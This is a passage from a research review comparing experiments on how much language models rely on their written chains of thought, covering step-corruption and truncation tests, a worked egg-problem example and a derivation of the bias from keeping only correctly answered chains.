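All these before-and-after tests used small models and simple tasks, which limits what they can show. Yu and colleagues' models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Xin's had at most 14 billion. A much larger model might solve many of the same puzzles without a chain, and training could then affect its reliance on the chain differently. Dalton chose the Instruct version of Olmo because the reasoning version's chains grew too long as the sums got longer. The study therefore covers short worked solutions, and its results may not apply to the long checks that reasoning models write late in their chains.

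## Where the experiments agree and where they conflict

The main experiments put the cut-off anywhere from the first step of a chain to the last. Much of this spread arises because they change different things, measure the answer in different ways and leave out different chains.

| Experiment | Change | Text after the change | Measure of the answer | Left out | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
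| Ye and colleagues | One false step | Removed | Margin of its first token | Wrong answers | Peak effect at 62.5–100% of steps, summarised as 70–85% |
| Garcia, GSM8K | One false third | Kept | Accuracy | Solutions with under four steps | Last third with an answer line, no clear point without it |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | One false step | Removed, then the model continues | Accuracy | Wrong answers, chains under three steps | None up to 75%, only a gradual decline |
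| Zhai and colleagues | Cut after each step | Removed | First correct forced answer | Wrong answers | About 8–39% of steps |
| Scalena and colleagues | Cut after each sentence | Removed | Largest rise in confidence | Questions answered correctly without reasoning, small gains in confidence | 13–68% of tokens |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | Cut after each sentence or calculation | Removed | Forced answer that stays correct | Problems without a usable chain from all three versions, replies that resumed calculating | Usually near the end |
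| Boppana and colleagues | None | Not read | Probe | Questions with known errors | Early on MMLU, gradual on GPQA-Diamond |

Some findings agree despite these differences. Forced answers and probes both tend to show the answer early when a model can nearly answer the question unaided, and the answer tends to settle late when the model has to work through a long calculation. Text after an apparent cut-off can still change the answer if it contains enough errors. Scalena and colleagues found this when they altered half the numbers in that text.

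A "step" is a different amount of text in each study. Scalena and colleagues split chains after every sentence. Zhai and colleagues split them at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", then merge any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. One of their steps can contain several sentences, so an answer that becomes available in the third sentence may count as available after step 1. But counting words instead of steps changes their percentages only slightly. For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, it lowers redundancy from 77.8% to 73.0%.

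### Do late steps matter on GSM8K?

Ye and colleagues report that errors late in a GSM8K chain have almost no effect on the answer margin. Garcia found that making the last third of the chain false lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points.

Keeping or removing the later text can't explain this difference, because no text follows an error at the very end. In both tests, the model reads correct early steps followed by a false ending, but Garcia's ending includes the answer line. Garcia makes numbers false by adding one, so "The answer is 18" would become "The answer is 19", and the model can copy the 19. Ye and colleagues' example for the egg problem lists the answer separately from the two reasoning steps, so their corrupted chains probably end at a reasoning step, with no answer line to copy.

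Garcia's comparison of the two formats supports this explanation. Without the answer line, the loss fell from 76 points to 4, much closer to what Ye and colleagues report. The link between the missing line and the low NLDD scores is still an inference, because the two studies used different models and nobody has measured NLDD on the same chains with and without the line.

The studies' scoring methods may add to the difference. Garcia compares whole numbers, while NLDD scores only the first token, so it could miss a change from 18 to 19 in Gemma 2, where both numbers start with the same token. One of Ye and colleagues' example errors changes 30 to 32, which would be just as hard to detect if it were the final result.

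The two studies also disagree about earlier steps, but in the opposite direction. Average NLDD on GSM8K is between 61.5% and 97%, so errors at some positions must have a large effect. In Garcia's test, making the first or middle third of the chain false had almost no effect on Qwen 2.5-3B. The treatment of later text probably does explain this disagreement. Garcia left correct later steps and the answer line in place, so the model could take the answer from them. Ye and colleagues removed everything after the error, so some of the lost margin may come from the missing text.

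An experiment could separate these causes by testing four versions of each chain, with the step either true or false and the later text either kept or removed. Running all four with and without the answer line would show how much of each result comes from the false step, the missing text and the answer line.

### Does Gemma 2 rely on its steps?

On GSM8K, a false step reduces Gemma 2 9B's answer margin by 61.5% on average, which suggests that the model relies on its reasoning. But when the same model continued from a false step, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* counted 94.5% of the errors as ignored.

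These percentages are not directly comparable. A margin can shrink by 61.5% while the correct token stays ahead, and some of the drop may only mean that Gemma is more likely to write another step than to answer. The continuation test counts wrong answers, which made up 3.9% of its GSM8K cases.

Whether Gemma can keep writing probably explains much of the conflict too. Suppose the chain for the egg problem stops after the false step "16 − 3 − 4 = 8". If Gemma must answer at once, it has to correct the 8 to 9 and double it without writing anything down. If it can continue, it can write "9 × 2 = 18" and then give the answer. So Gemma may need to write out a calculation before it answers, but not need any particular line of that calculation to be correct. Both results would then be right. This is an inference, because neither study gave Gemma the same false steps both with and without the chance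 to keep writing.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* has the model continue its reasoning after an error, arguing that asking for the answer in a separate turn would let the model solve the problem again from the question. But the model can also do this when it continues, because the question is still in the input and each new step gives it more room to redo the work. Continuing is therefore a good test of whether an error spreads, but a weak test of whether the model would have used the true step.

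The choice of errors may also contribute, because most errors in the continuation test changed an operator, which may have left the line's result correct. But even changed numbers led to a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. The size of the numerical error seems to matter little, since the study's rate of wrong answers on GSM8K varied by no more than 4 points across three changes: adding 1 to a number, doubling it, and doubling it and adding 3.

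### One chain with four horizons

An invented example shows how four tests could disagree about the same model and the same chain. Suppose the chain for the egg problem has six steps:

1. Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs.
2. That leaves 16 − 7 = 9 eggs.
3. Each egg sells for $2.
4. She makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.
5. Check: two dollars for each of 9 eggs is 18.
6. The answer is 18.

The figures in the table are also invented. The experimenter doesn't count the answer line as a step in the NLDD test, and doesn't use it in the continuation test because no reasoning follows it.

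| Step | False step, then cut: NLDD (%) | False step, rest kept: accuracy lost (points) | Cut after true step: forced answer correct (%) | False step, then continue: wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 2 | 90 | 35 |
| 3 | 65 | 1 | 92 | 25 |
| 4 | 120 | 3 | 98 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 98 | 2 |
| 6 | – | 70 | 100 | – |

When the model is forced to answer early, the horizon is at step 2. Once it has the 9, it can double that number using the price in the question, without writing any more steps.

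In the continuation test, the reasoning horizon is step 3, the last step where an error often reaches the answer. If step 3 gives the price of each egg as $3 instead of $2, the model writes "9 × 3 = 27" and repeats the wrong price in its check. But if the error is in step 4, as in "9 × 2 = 20", the check gives 18 and the model corrects itself.

NLDD peaks at step 4, where the model reads a wrong total just before it answers. An error in step 5 does much less damage because the correct total is still in step 4. If the experimenter counted the answer line as a step, the peak could move to step 6.

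Corrupting steps in place gives a horizon at step 6, the answer line. The model copies its answer from that line, so an error in any other step makes little difference. Without that line, this test might show no sensitive step, because steps 4 and 5 both contain the number 18.

The four horizons fall 33%, 50%, 67% and 100% of the way through the chain, although the model behaves consistently across the tests. It can double 9 unaided, it copies a stated answer, and its check catches only some errors. The tests also use different definitions of the horizon. For forced answers, it is the earliest point at which the chain so far is sufficient for the answer. For NLDD, it is the step that does the most damage when corrupted, and for the continuation test, as interpreted here, it is the last step with a sizeable effect.

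### Keeping only correct answers

The chains a study includes can also affect the horizon it measures. Ye and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* all keep only chains that end in a correct answer. This makes a wrong answer after a change easier to interpret, but these chains may respond differently from those that end in a wrong answer.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the size of the resulting bias. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let A be 1 if the model's answer changes as it should after the experimenter's edit, and 0 otherwise. The average of A over all chains is E[A], and its average over correct chains is E[AC]/E[C]. So:

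gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C]

The top of the last fraction is the covariance of A and C, which is positive if the two tend to occur together. The bottom is the share of correct answers. This gives:

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Suppose a model answers 5 of 10 problems correctly. After an edit, its answer changes as it should on 4 of those 5 and on 2 of the other 5. The rate is 60% over all chains and 80% over correct ones. The covariance between answering correctly and changing as it should is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing it by 0.5, the share of problems answered correctly, gives 0.2, which is the 20-percentage-point difference between the two rates.

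#### The gap in GLM-5.3

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems made of linked operations. The model solved each problem, then separately solved a version with one intermediate value changed. A program worked out the correct answer to both. These are the results for the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems:

| | Changed version correct | Changed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 299 | 216 |
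| Original wrong | 208 | 277 |

The rate is 50.7% (507/1,000) over all problems and 58.1% (299/515) among those that GLM-5.3 originally solved. The gap is 7.4 points, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 10.4. It was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For two other models it was 2.4 and 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

The formula applies to any test, but these figures are poor estimates of the bias in studies of reasoning horizons. Pan and Pan changed the problem rather than a chain the model had written, so their test largely measures whether the model can solve two similar problems. A model that solves one will often solve the other, so a positive gap is unsurprising. Differences in difficulty also contribute to the gap. Variation in the number of operations that could be changed accounts for 43% of the gap for GLM-5.3.

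The gap can also be negative. Suppose a model's written reasoning nearly always fails on a set of hard problems, and most of its few correct answers are guesses. Keeping only correct answers would then select mostly chains the model didn't rely on. In an example with invented figures, Pan and Pan show that this can reverse the ranking of two models. The model that relies on its chain 70% of the time scores 31% after filtering, while the one that relies on it 45% of the time scores 50%.

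#### How much each study leaves out

Zhai and colleagues drop about a quarter of their chains. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* removes wrong answers and short chains, which leaves 86% of its GSM8K questions, 75% of those from MMLU and 58% of those from BBH. It argues that its comparison of easy and hard tasks is still sound because filtering biases every level of difficulty in the same direction. But the bias can be larger at some levels than at others. Gemma answered 93% of high-school psychology questions correctly and 36% of college mathematics questions, so the filter removes few of the psychology questions and most of the mathematics questions. This could make the trend with difficulty look steeper or shallower than it is.

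Scalena and colleagues don't require a correct final answer, but they do require the reasoning to raise confidence in the correct answer, which probably removes most wrong answers too. They drop questions that the model can answer without reasoning, whereas Zhai and colleagues keep them. Many of these questions probably count as solved after step 1, which may be one reason why Zhai and colleagues' cut-offs tend to be earlier.

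Boppana and colleagues don't filter by correctness, and neither does Garcia's main GSM8K test. In Garcia's test, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of the problems correctly with unaltered chains, so a filter would hardly change the result and can't explain the 76-point loss. Filtering is also unlikely to explain the two results for Gemma, because the studies that produced them both kept only correct answers.

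#### Which way would a horizon move?

The formula gives the bias in an average effect, but a horizon depends on how the effect varies along the chain. Suppose that, over all chains, an error changes the answer 50% of the time at step 3 and 46% at step 6. If filtering adds 2 points at step 3 and 10 points at step 6, the rates become 52% and 56%, and the peak moves from step 3 to step 6. The peak doesn't move if filtering adds the same amount at both steps, and a different pattern could move it earlier.

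The share of correct answers is the same at every position, so the bias depends on how the covariance changes from one step to the next. The three studies that filter this way don't report effects by position for the chains they left out, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

Filtering may make the cut-off for the shortest sufficient prefix look earlier. Zhai and colleagues found less redundancy on harder problems, and the chains they dropped probably came mostly from those. But a chain that ends in a wrong answer may have no prefix that gives the right one, so their measure can't always place its cut-off. They could include these chains by using the model's own final answer as the target.
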